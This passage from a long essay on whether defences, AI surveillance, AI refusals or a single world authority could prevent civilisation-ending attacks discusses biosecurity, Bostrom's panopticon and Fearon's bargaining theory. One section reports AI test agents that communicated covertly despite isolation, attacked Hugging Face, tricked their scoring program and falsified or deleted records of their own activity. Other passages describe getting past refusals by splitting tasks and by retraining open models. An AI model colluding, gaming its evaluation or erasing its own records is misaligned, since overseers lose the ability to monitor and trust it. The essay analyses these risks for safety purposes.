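The software model also assumes that nobody introduces new flaws, whereas programmers add them constantly. Defenders win in the long run only if they can find flaws faster than new ones appear. A mature civilisation might come close to meeting the model's assumption if it could stop rewriting its software and repair what it has. Automated tools may also lead both sides to the same flaws more often than human searchers do, which would favour defence.

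All this assumes that defenders spend the money. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations with outdated cybersecurity, points out that an attacker who invests something beats a defender who invests nothing. In the formula, if D is zero, the attacker can exploit every flaw they find. A civilisation could therefore be rich enough to protect everyone and still leave hospitals, towns or whole countries unprotected.

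Maturity also takes away the technological lead that often keeps well-funded defenders ahead of attackers today. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that near a performance ceiling there may be little or no such lead. The outcome then depends more on whether the technology itself favours attack or defence. The paper gives the example of a very capable protein-prediction system, which may still not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker system.

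### Biology as the test

Among the weapons that small groups might one day obtain, pathogens are the hardest to defend against because they multiply after release. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave them to future work. Whether the four conditions hold depends on what the defender tries to cover. A vaccine programme has to cover an enormous number of possible pathogens one by one, while clean air, masks and disinfection cover the few routes by which pathogens travel.

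Far-ultraviolet light is the most discussed way of disinfecting the air. Lamps at about 222 nanometres kill microbes, but people can stay in the room because the outermost layers of skin and the surface of the eye absorb most of this light. In a 2022 experiment, Ewan Eadie and colleagues continuously released bacteria into a room-sized chamber ventilated at an ordinary three air changes an hour. Five filtered lamps reduced the number of live bacteria in the air by 98.4 per cent, equivalent to adding 184 air changes an hour. Exposure stayed within the American guideline for skin over an eight-hour day. The experiment did not measure how many infections the lamps would prevent. Lamps also protect people less when they talk face to face, and do not protect them from contaminated food.

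A lamp costs from several hundred to a few thousand dollars. Shulman once remarked that space in a biosafety level 3 laboratory, where scientists work with dangerous airborne microbes, costs only a small multiple of what property in San Francisco does. Nielsen, who reports the remark as slightly tongue-in-cheek, puts both very roughly at $1,000 per square foot. At that price, a 150-square-foot laboratory would cost about $150,000, while five lamps at $500 each would cost $2,500. A frightened rich society could afford to build rooms like these laboratories, but it could probably get much of the benefit from lamps for far less.

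Protective equipment is even cheaper. If a reusable half-face mask costs $30, one for every person on Earth would cost about $240 billion. By comparison, Nielsen cites an estimate that the United States alone spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014. The best common filters for these masks stop 99.97 per cent of test particles, but air leaks in around the edges, so under American workplace rules a half-face mask is counted as reducing exposure only tenfold. People would also need to have the masks before an attack and wear them until it ended, and most would want to take them off to eat and sleep.

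Masks are useful only if somebody notices the danger in time. Hospitals may miss a pathogen that spreads for weeks before it causes symptoms, so monitoring programmes look for genetic material in sewage, in the air or in swabs from travellers. Tests for known pathogens are cheap but cannot find a new one. Sequencing everything in a sample can, but it costs more because most of the material is harmless. If infections double every three days, an outbreak detected when it has reached one person in 1,000 will reach half the population in about 27 days. Detecting it at one in 100,000 gives about 47 days. A hundredfold improvement in sensitivity adds only about three weeks, which is enough to hand out masks from a warehouse but not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

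Defences against contagion don't have to be perfect, which makes the defender's task easier than in missile defence. If each infected person would otherwise infect ten others, measures that prevent more than 90 per cent of those infections bring the average below one, and the outbreak shrinks. The remaining infections kill some people but do not lead to a pandemic. An attacker who cannot rely on contagion would have to expose over a billion people directly to cause large-scale harm, which is a much larger undertaking than releasing a single contagious agent.

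However, the protection doesn't extend to everything people depend on. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms made of the mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Some scientists believe that normal immune defences would fail to recognise them and that they could spread throughout the biosphere. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, reports that many researchers who had worked towards creating such organisms warned of the danger in the journal *Science* and publicly gave up the work. People might survive indoors behind filters, but they can't enclose every forest and field.

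### AI and the present balance

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study according to which offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and AI may tilt the balance further towards it. One study is weak evidence about a whole field, however. The report also warns that work on defensive AI can speed up attacks, since a tool that finds flaws in software is useful to both sides. It treats how to steer the balance as an open question.

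*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives some direct evidence about one part of the worry, that AI will turn novices into capable actors. In this laboratory trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, and the participants received no training in laboratory technique.

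Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference well within what chance would produce. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, so Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks. In that analysis, the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

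The result is evidence against the idea that the AI of 2025 could replace practical skill, and it suggests that a lack of manual skill still keeps many people from becoming capable actors. It is much weaker evidence about later models or trained biologists, and it is no evidence about the far limit of technology, where robots might do the manual work and practical skill would no longer be a barrier.

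### Sotos's case against lasting defence

Sotos considers the hope that somebody will soon invent a defence against any weapon that threatens civilisation. He gives several reasons from biology to doubt this, though he calls them speculative.

Sotos's main reason is the number of possible attacks. If living things have a million weaknesses and each takes a year to remedy, civilisation is in danger for a million years even if every defence succeeds. The number could be higher. The genome of influenza A has about 14,000 units, and changing any two can produce about 880 million variants. Only a small fraction would be viable and meaningfully different, but he thinks it would be very hard to devise treatments that work against all of them.

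This is a strong objection to vaccines and drugs, which have to fit their target. It is weaker against lamps and filters, since a filter traps particles of a certain size whatever their genes contain. The same reply applies to a theoretical argument that Sotos takes from Cooper. The computer scientist Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can correctly identify every possible computer virus, and Cooper infers that no medical treatment could stop every possible biological one. Sotos isn't sure that the theorem applies to biology. Even if it does, it limits defences that have to tell harmful things from harmless ones, which isn't necessary when sterilising all the air in a room. It would limit Drexler's active shields much more, because they would have to pick out threats in a world full of harmless bacteria.

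Sotos also stresses that defences take a long time to deploy. After an attack with a new pathogen, people have to detect it, study it, develop a remedy, test it, make perhaps billions of doses and deliver them, all before the disease takes hold. Equipment that cleans the air in buildings could avoid this delay, because it can be installed before anybody knows what the attack will be. But defenders would have to equip most of the world's buildings in advance, including those of people who can't pay, and keep the equipment working through decades without an attack.

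Some defences may be impossible in principle. Every known organism adjusts the activity of its genes to its surroundings. If an attack exploited that ability, the only complete remedy might be to remove the ability, which would presumably kill the patient. A barrier that keeps the agent out of the body avoids this problem, but people need food, air and contact with others, and each of these could let the agent in. People may also refuse some defences. If hospitals came to treat cancer with viruses, as in Sotos's example, patients might refuse vaccination against those viruses because it would rule out the treatment.

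Finally, somebody has to decide to use the defences, and an attacker can target that decision. A government that hesitates or believes false reports may leave a working defence unused. Giving everyone the remedy and letting each person decide when to take it would avoid relying on a central decision, but Sotos thinks it would require more trust in the population than any government has yet shown. Lamps that are always on need no decision in an emergency, unlike masks, lockdowns and active shields.

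An attack could also bring civilisation down without killing most people directly, if it caused enough disorder in the power, water and transport that crowded societies depend on. Shulman's idea of local production is the natural response, since a town that can make what it needs is harder to starve.

These replies make a fairly good case that defenders could withstand contagious disease if they protect the routes of infection early. They don't show that technological maturity alone brings safety. All of them require heavy spending on dangers that may never appear, and the next weapon may not be biological.

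### What nature permits

Nielsen focuses on the conditions that make weapons possible rather than on particular weapons. Nielsen thinks the greatest danger of an artificial superintelligence, a system far better than humans at almost every intellectual task, is the power it confers, though many people worry that it would escape human control. A perfectly obedient system could help a doomsday sect as readily as it could help a hospital. Companies can train their own systems to refuse dangerous requests, but armies and idealists may build systems that do not refuse, and users can retrain openly published systems to comply.

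Nielsen traces the problem to knowledge itself. Someone who understands what makes a virus spread can use that knowledge to design a gene therapy or to cause a pandemic. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and helped lead to nuclear weapons. In his latest statement of the argument, he compares efforts to make AI safe to efforts to make safe matches. Societies controlled fire by changing the world around the match, with fire-resistant materials, building codes, alarms and fire brigades. He thinks the deeper question is "whether reality itself is safe".

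A civilisation might fail to notice that its world is unsafe. Nielsen's 2023 notes give the example of an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere, which smothers ordinary fires, and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire. Anyone who learned enough chemistry to make some oxygen and a strong spark could ignite the sand, and the fire could spread across the planet because burning magnesium can draw oxygen out of carbon dioxide. The inhabitants would find this danger absurd until they understood the chemistry needed to start the fire.

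Whether such a "recipe for ruin" exists depends on a society's circumstances as well as the laws of nature. A disease that devastates one population may be harmless to another that is immune. The order of invention matters too. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield, which could arrive before or after many countries have long-range missiles. On the magnesium planet, people who learned the chemistry slowly and carefully might clear firebreaks before anybody struck a spark. This gives defenders some hope, because a civilisation can influence which inventions come first even if it will eventually make them all.

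Nielsen's harder case is a "dominant" recipe, which is extremely difficult to defend against in any environment and with any other technology. One example would be a cheap method of creating a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers logically possible but implausible. He takes self-replicating machines more seriously. If a dominant recipe exists, destruction keeps its advantage over defence at technological maturity, as Bostrom feared it might, and further research into defence doesn't help.

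Nuclear physics gives a reason to take Bostrom's possibility seriously. A splitting uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts, while the bonds that hold a solid together have only a few electronvolts per atom. No wall of ordinary matter can withstand a nuclear explosion at close range, and better materials will not change that, because they rely on the same kind of bonds. The energy is also cheap. Nielsen calculates that electricity equal to a one-kilotonne explosion would cost around $50,000, so the energy of the Hiroshima bomb would cost under $1 million. The difficulty of obtaining fissile material and the fear of retaliation are what protect cities. A mature civilisation could disperse its people, live deep underground or intercept the weapon, but it could not make a crowded city on the surface able to withstand a bomb inside it.

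The best reply to this worry, as Nielsen himself presents it, is that humanity has usually dealt with new dangers as they appeared. Damage to the ozone layer led to the Montreal Protocol, and nuclear weapons led to the non-proliferation treaty. Similarly, people could control the equipment for making viruses and use superintelligent systems to help with defence. Nielsen accepts that this approach has worked well and expects it to keep working in the short term, but he worries that superintelligence might uncover dangers much faster than institutions can respond. That is a serious objection to a hopeful view of the coming decades. It has less force at maturity, when discovery has nearly stopped and defenders have had time to catch up, although a dominant recipe would remain a threat however long they had.

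Nielsen calls the opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that civilisation is extremely unlikely to acquire abilities that make its extinction nearly inevitable, even without much stronger policing or world government. He regards the two hypotheses as ends of a range, and thinks people choose a place on it largely by professional intuition. In his view, physicists and chemists have a feel for how much power matter contains, and economists often do not. Neither intuition is good evidence about inventions that nobody has made. A successful defence against every known weapon would not show that defences can outmatch all weapons, since the dangerous one may still be unknown. If somebody found a weapon that no defence could stop, the only protection would be to prevent people from building it.

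## Could AI systems stop destructive acts before they happen?

A weapon that defeats every defence does no harm if somebody stops everyone who tries to build or use it. No police force could watch eight billion people closely enough to do this, but AI systems perhaps could. They might also refuse to help make the weapon, or one of them might become powerful enough to keep order everywhere.

### Preventive policing

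The preventive policing that Bostrom finds lacking today would have to stop almost every would-be destroyer. Ordinary policing works largely by catching some murderers after the event and deterring others. Neither helps against someone who is willing to die and can kill millions on the first attempt. The police would have to notice the preparations and step in before the act.

Whether AI systems can stop a destructive act before it happens depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether an observer can tell them apart from innocent activity. The police have plenty of time to discover a plot that needs a year's work with unusual equipment. In the easy-nukes scenario, a plotter needs only glass, metal and a battery, so the police would have to monitor the inside of every home.

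Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate, would let AI systems stop destructive acts before they happen. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI systems classify what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station reviews the feed and can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, and both AI systems and people watch the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name "freedom tag" to remind readers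 how a government could use such a system.

Watching eight billion people at $140 per person per year would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. Bostrom puts this at under 1 per cent of world output and thinks savings from reducing ordinary crime could outweigh it. States would have to cooperate to cover every country, because a plotter could move to one without tags. The system also would not stop the governments that run it from attacking each other.

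Timing is another difficulty. Bostrom imagines a blogger who explains how anyone could use a newly published laboratory result to cause mass destruction. The police might then have only hours or days to act, while a reliable surveillance network would take years to build. He considers building the network in advance and leaving most of it switched off until it is needed.

### What a very good detector would miss

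Bostrom's rough figure of one would-be destroyer per million people implies 8,000 among eight billion. A detector that misses 0.1 per cent of them catches 7,992 and leaves 8 free. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it flags about 8 million innocent people.

If a single person can end civilisation, 8 undetected plotters are almost as bad as 8,000. This detector has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of catching all 8,000. To have a 99 per cent chance, it could miss no more than about one plotter in 800,000. As new generations grow up, it would also miss another plotter roughly every eight years, assuming about 130 million births a year and the same rate of one plotter per million people.

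AI detection works much better against weapons that need many users. In the easy-nukes scenario, destroying civilisation might take several hundred people who each blow up a city. If eight plotters escaped detection, they could destroy eight cities, a disaster that would still probably fall short of Bostrom's threshold. If the hundreds have to work together, even a poor detector may be enough. If it detects only 2 per cent of plotters, each independently of the others, the chance that it misses every member of a conspiracy of 300 is about 0.2 per cent, and one arrest could expose the rest.

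Nobody knows in advance which kind of weapon to expect. Bostrom suggests that if a technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, the number they could kill may be about equally likely to be a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The table shows the deaths in each case if every free plotter strikes once and each kills different people.

| Deaths each plotter can cause | With 8,000 plotters free | With 8 plotters free |
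|---|---|---|
| 1 million | everyone | 8 million |
| 10 million | everyone | 80 million |
| 100 million | everyone | 800 million |
| 1 billion | everyone | everyone |
| everyone | everyone | everyone |

The detector keeps three of the five cases below Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths, which all five would otherwise exceed. On these rough guesses, it removes 60 per cent of the risk from such weapons. That is a large benefit, but the remaining risk still leaves civilisation far from safe.

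The detector flags about 1,000 innocent people for every plotter it catches. If each false alarm leads only to a call from an officer, it is a nuisance. If the police imprison everyone flagged, the world's prison population rises by about 70 per cent. Bostrom mentions a possible policy of locking up anybody with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city, but a person flagged by this detector has only a 0.1 per cent chance of being a plotter. He also expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which is a tenth as many as this detector flags.

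A second check with the same error rates and independent mistakes would clear all but 8,000 of the innocent people, but it would also clear 8 more plotters, leaving 16 free. Real checks would be less independent, since both would flag some of the same innocent people, such as a hobby chemist with flasks in the garage.

Bostrom also suggests tagging only a list of "individuals of heightened concern". Tagging 8 million people would cost about $1.1 billion a year, a thousandth of the cost of tagging everyone. But drawing up the list would require information about the whole population, and the list would omit any plotters the detector missed.

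### AI systems that refuse

AI systems could also limit destructive acts without cameras in every home. Suppose they come to do nearly all skilled work, including in laboratories and factories, and all of them refuse to help with mass killing. After a generation or two, few people would still know how to design a pathogen or build a bomb by themselves. A would-be destroyer would lack the capacity for large-scale harm unless they could obtain a system that did not refuse. In Sotos's terms, E would fall from the number of people with dangerous skills to the number with access to such a system.

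The refusals would have to be extremely reliable. If a system refuses 99.9 per cent of the time and a plotter can make 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. A plotter could also split the work into harmless-looking tasks and give each to a different system. To detect this, the systems would have to share information about their users, which is another form of surveillance.

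Open-weight models are a bigger problem because their developers publish the numerical parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the models. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining one to give far more help with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars.

For now, open-weight models are weaker than the best closed models, which developers keep on their own computers. This gap gives society some time to learn what a more capable model makes possible before everyone can use one that doesn't refuse harmful requests.

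At technological maturity, the best AI systems stop improving and the open ones catch up. AI systems' refusal to help with destructive acts would then protect civilisation only if nobody ever published, stole or secretly trained a capable system that doesn't refuse. Preventing that would require somebody to control or monitor the computers that can run such systems. This is easier than monitoring every home as long as the most capable AI needs large data centres, but better algorithms keep reducing the hardware needed for a given level of ability.

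### A single protector

A single authority could enforce such controls everywhere. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. So could a moral code that everyone follows and enforces, for example by treating people who follow it better than people who do not. A government of all of Earth would not count if independent space colonies were within reach.

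A superintelligent singleton might go almost unnoticed, enforcing a few background rules and leaving its inhabitants to pursue their own goals. It would have no rival at its own level, so it would not be in an arms race, and it could extend preventive policing to every country. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form.

He also warns that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad." Today, people can flee a ruinous regime, its neighbours can overtake or invade it, and its subjects can see that others live better, but a bad singleton would face none of these checks.

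The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has a more specific proposal. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, imagines a machine with access to worldwide surveillance and command of a vast number of robots. He wants its intelligence to be only modestly superhuman, though he describes this as being as far above humans as humans are above apes. Its builders would give it these goals and limits:

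- help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of ordinary goods;
- prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to do its job;
- avoid altering its own goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence;
- avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them beforehand;
- listen to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misunderstood its instructions;
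- hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a period Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary.

Goertzel argues that nobody can halt technological progress, that destruction takes less and less money and skill, and that human regulators are too slow to keep up. He doesn't want permanent limits on technology. He thinks a temporary AI guardian would be much easier to build than an AI that stays friendly while it improves itself without limit.

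Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who also write about AI risk, dispute that last claim. According to *Nanny AI*, an online reference entry, they suggested that building a safe guardian would require solving most of the problems of friendly AI anyway. Their case is strong because the machine has to understand human wishes correctly to know what a strong majority would oppose. If it gets them wrong, it can act on the mistake with an army of robots. Telling the machine to consider that it has misread its instructions might not help, because it might misread that instruction too. Goertzel admits that this problem has no perfect solution.

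He is more persuasive in answering the fear that the machine would become a tyrant out of greed. He argues that the saying "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and that a machine built to pursue certain goals has no obvious reason to exchange them for selfish ones. But the machine could still do harm if its builders gave it the wrong goals.

Even a guardian that worked perfectly for 200 years would only postpone the problem. Goertzel says he has no idea what would happen afterwards, and that the purpose of the delay is to find out. His later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a guardian that would hold back greater intelligence permanently. That guardian would have to keep its rules intact forever.

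### Who would hold the capacity?

Preventive policing, refusal and a single protector all take the capacity for large-scale harm away from ordinary people and concentrate it in AI systems and whoever controls them. An agency that can stop anyone anywhere can probably also attack anyone anywhere. Bostrom allows that a world authority might keep nuclear weapons in case a state rebelled.

By Sotos's formula, this exchange makes civilisation safer only if the controller is less likely to cause the catastrophe than all the people it disarms combined. His million virus engineers create a yearly risk of about one in 1,000. If a single controller disarms them all but has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing the catastrophe itself, the risk becomes ten times higher.

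Rulers have not earned that much trust. The Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's population in less than four years, and a world government that killed the same share of humanity would pass Bostrom's threshold. A ruler who kills on that scale today risks revolt and economic collapse, but AI police could suppress the revolt and robots could replace the workers. Bostrom raises this possibility and replies that the motive would weaken too, since the ruler could stay in power without mass killing and a richer economy could easily support everyone. That reply offers some reassurance about rulers who want power or wealth, but less about those who kill for an ideology.

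The controllers might also lose control of their AI systems. In July 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) could exploit software flaws. It had not given them internet access or a way to communicate with each other. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, about 1,200 agents nevertheless exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

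*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes a coordinated hack by AI agents that lasted several days. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated it with a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that the agents had worked together on ways to trick the program that scored their test, and had discovered how to falsify or delete records of their own activity.

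OpenAI's staff had an earlier chance to stop its agents from hacking Hugging Face. *How did OpenAI's agent swarm hack Hugging Face?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the staff noticed agents misusing an internal system, repaired the system and resumed the tests, but by the company's own account did not grasp the wider implications. The article also mentions similar hacking incidents reported by three other developers, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI.

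The agents were not attempting mass killing. They ran with reduced safeguards, and one security specialist blamed the attack on about 200 test tasks that were impossible to complete. The case is therefore weak evidence about how a carefully built guardian would behave, but much stronger evidence that two safeguards any guardian would need can fail. Builders might have separate AI systems check one another, but hundreds of these agents worked together even though OpenAI had tried to isolate them. Builders might also rely on records of what the systems had done, but these agents learned to tamper with their records.

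METR now wants independent researchers to look into the causes of such incidents. The Decoder, a news site, lists questions such as whether training had reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents deceived people, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. A full investigation of one incident could take weeks or months. It would be reckless to put AI systems in charge of the world's police before their developers can answer these questions about a test.

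### Would surveillance create more destroyers?

Even if controllers kept control of their AI systems, the way they ruled could make the danger worse. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the people who would destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat Ye Wenjie's father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and the authorities force her into a labour brigade. She comes to despise humanity and later invites an alien civilisation to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance gradually leads to totalitarian rule, which makes the world more vulnerable by producing more people like her.

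His evidence is thin. It consists of the novel and scholarship on the death-loving side of totalitarian movements, and he does not estimate how many people such regimes radicalise. The size of the effect matters. The detector in the earlier example reduces the number of free plotters a thousandfold, so repression would have to create a thousand times as many plotters to cancel that reduction. A much smaller increase would matter against a weapon that one person can use. A detector with a 99 per cent chance of catching all of 8,000 plotters would have only about a 90 per cent chance of catching all of 80,000.

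Ćirković accepts that the Panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky world, but he would first try to deradicalise potential destroyers and map which lines of research lead to dangerous inventions.

Bostrom accepts that surveillance could lead to tyranny. He calls a system kept on standby "turnkey totalitarianism", which carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it. A majority could also use it to impose its views on people with unpopular beliefs, who would no longer be able to stay anonymous. He replies that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a government from building a worse one in a panic. This may well be true, but a government could use the same argument to justify surveillance at any time.

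### Watching without learning everything

A police officer who suspects that a bag contains a bomb can open it, but will then see everything private inside. A sniffer dog can detect explosives without revealing the bag's other contents. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) use the term "structured transparency" for the general aim of letting people put information to good use without also making it available for misuse.

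*Security without dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) applies the idea to threats such as bioterrorism and rogue AI. Its tools include redaction, which removes details that the watchers don't need, and filters that block improper questions. A filter might let an agency ask who has bought a suspicious combination of laboratory equipment but not who attended a protest. Limits on the number of questions would stop the agency from working through the whole population one person at a time.

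Bostrom would also require several independent bodies to give permission before the system could operate. Suppose five of nine institutions must approve, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of becoming corrupt. The chance that at least five are corrupt is then about 0.09 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for an institution acting alone. But a coup or a popular ideology could corrupt all nine at once. The rule also allows five institutions to block a search that the police may need to carry out within hours.

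These limits work best when the watchers know exactly what to look for. A bomb-sniffing dog, for example, finds only the explosives it has learned to smell. A mature civilisation would have an advantage because it would know of nearly every dangerous technology. However, the limits do not prevent false alarms, and somebody has to make the watchers obey them.

The writer David Brin thinks that restrictions on surveillance cannot stop elites from watching people for long. In *On Surveillance and Privacy*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he says he has spent a decade asking for one major historical case where they did, and nobody has named one. He would rather let citizens watch the authorities in return. That could expose an officer who spies on a former lover, but it would do less to restrain a government whose AI police no longer need the public's cooperation.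 If citizens could see every camera feed, plotters could also see which places the cameras miss.

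## Would abundance and better bargaining remove the reasons for war?

Even if AI police stopped every private plot, governments could still attack each other. Unlike some lone attackers, governments seldom want mass death for its own sake. They fight for land, wealth, security or status. If technology made these things easy to obtain, or easier to bargain over, governments might lose the motive for large-scale harm even if they kept their weapons.

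### When everyone can have plenty

Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024) describes "Paretotopian" outcomes, in which almost everyone is better off than today and almost nobody is worse off. When two states divide a fixed stock of resources, one can gain only if the other loses. Drexler argues that the prospect of vastly more resources weakens this opposition. He assumes logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to its owner, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 matters as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

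Suppose two states hold 50 units each. If the total grows by half and they share it equally, each has 75, but a state that seized 90 per cent would have 135. On the logarithmic scale, the equal share is a gain of 0.41 and the seizure a gain of 0.99. If the total instead grows a thousandfold, the gains are 6.9 and 7.5. If a failed attempt at seizure leaves a state with its original 50 units, the attempt is worth making when its chance of success exceeds 41 per cent in the first case and 92 per cent in the second. If failure could also mean destruction, the required chance of success would be higher in both cases.

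This argument works only while the growth is still to come. Once each state has 50,000 units, seizing 90 per cent of the total is a gain of 0.59, the same as when each had 50. Drexler says leaders must face what is in effect a single decision about the whole expansion. At the usual 3.5 per cent a year, the world economy would take about 200 years to grow a thousandfold, so the argument depends on AI speeding up growth enormously. A mature civilisation would already have had most of that growth, unless it was still spreading into space. Drexler's calculation therefore gives states a much weaker reason to keep the peace after maturity than before it.

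Abundance can bring lasting peace only if people eventually have enough. Drexler gives some grounds for thinking they will. He notes that most people would care far more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about doubling one of $100 million, so logarithmic utility exaggerates the appeal of further riches. Some wants can be satisfied completely, and people can share information goods without using them up. It is plausible that people could have enough food, housing and medicine, but less plausible that states could have enough military strength, because how much a state needs depends on how much its rivals have.

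### Does conquest still pay?

Bostrom reports that some international relations scholars, including Brooks and Gartzke, believe that conquest has become much less profitable in post-industrial economies and that this has helped keep the peace. Much of a modern country's wealth lies in its people's skills and business connections, which an invader can easily ruin and can't take home. Bostrom also cites Liberman, who disagrees. There is some historical support for Liberman's view, since Germany extracted enormous payments from occupied France during the Second World War.

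Advanced technology could make conquest more profitable again. If machines did nearly all the work, wealth would lie mainly in land, minerals, power stations and computers. An army could seize these and run them with its own machines, without help from the inhabitants. Bostrom mentions that automated manufacturing might make physical resources more valuable, and that population growth might do the same for farmland. The low returns to conquest may therefore depend on economies needing skilled and willing workers. If so, greater wealth would not keep those returns low.

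### A bargain that beats war

Even a profitable war is wasteful, because both sides lose lives and resources in the fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) showed that under broad conditions there is always some peaceful division of the disputed goods that both sides should prefer to war.

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100. The stronger has a 60 per cent chance of winning it in a war, which would cost each side 10. On average, war would leave the stronger side with 60 − 10 = 50 and the weaker with 40 − 10 = 30. Any peaceful split that gives the stronger side between 50 and 70 therefore leaves both at least as well off as fighting would. In general, if p is the stronger side's chance of victory and a and b are the stronger and weaker sides' costs, all measured as shares of the prize, this bargaining range runs from p − a to p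 + b. The range is wider if leaders dislike gambling.

Abundance enters Fearon's theory because he measures the costs of war against the value of what a state could win. If both sides had more to lose and less to gain, so that war cost each the equivalent of 30, the range of settlements that both prefer to war would widen to between 30 and 90. But such a range exists even if war costs each side only 1. Scarcity alone therefore doesn't explain why rational states fight, so abundance by itself can't guarantee peace.

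Fearon asks what prevents states from finding or keeping a bargain in this range. He finds two convincing causes, secret information and the inability to make binding promises, and a weaker third, prizes that cannot be divided. He leaves out irrational leaders and leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer its harms, though he thinks the second kind matters a great deal in practice. Neither kind of leader disappears when a country becomes rich.

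### Secrets and bluffs

If the stronger side in the example thinks it has a 75 per cent chance of victory, it will accept no less than 65. If the weaker side thinks its own chance is 50 per cent, it will accept no less than 40. These minimums add up to 105 out of 100, so there is no bargaining range.

Fully rational governments with the same information would agree on the odds, so if they disagree, one side must know something the other does not. They can't settle the disagreement just by talking, because each gets a better deal by exaggerating its strength. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, many Russians held the Japanese army in contempt. Japan could not change their minds by announcing how good its forces were, because Russia had no reason to believe it. Explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

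AI might let states prove their strength without giving away their plans. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni suggest in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022) that AI systems could make copies of themselves and let the copies inspect one another. The copies would report back only what the two sides need to reach a deal, for example that the true odds are 60 to 40. Sometimes the possibility of proof is enough to make both sides disclose everything, because rivals will assume that anyone who stays silent has something to hide.

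AI also creates new secrets. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to a race for superintelligence. It points out that satellites can reveal tanks and the rough size of a data centre, but the algorithms running inside are far harder to identify from a distance. Developers who keep their best models for internal use add to the secrecy. Openness could also backfire if a state learned that its rival was further ahead than it had feared.

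### A rival who is growing stronger

Two states can agree about everything and still fight if one of them expects to lose power. Suppose the prize is an income of 100 a year for ten years, and the winner of a war takes all the remaining income. As before, the stronger side has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and a war costs each side 10. If they fight at once, the weaker side can expect 390 (40 per cent of 1,000, less 10) and the stronger side 590. Both would do better to split each year's income 60–40, which would give the weaker side 400 and the stronger side 600 over the ten years.

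Now suppose the stronger side's chance of winning will rise after the first year. After that, it will need to offer only as much as the weaker side could expect from a war fought then. To keep the peace during the first year, it can give up at most all of that year's income.

| Stronger side's later chance of victory | Weaker side's best result if it waits | Weaker side's result if it fights now |
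|---|---|---|
| 65% | 405 | 390 |
| 70% | 360 | 390 |
| 80% | 270 | 390 |
| 95% | 135 | 390 |

The first year's income makes up for a shift to 65 per cent, but if the shift goes beyond about 67 per cent, the weaker side does better to attack at once. The stronger side would gladly promise to keep to the 60–40 split, but nobody could enforce that promise later. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept, even if it does not fear being attacked. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

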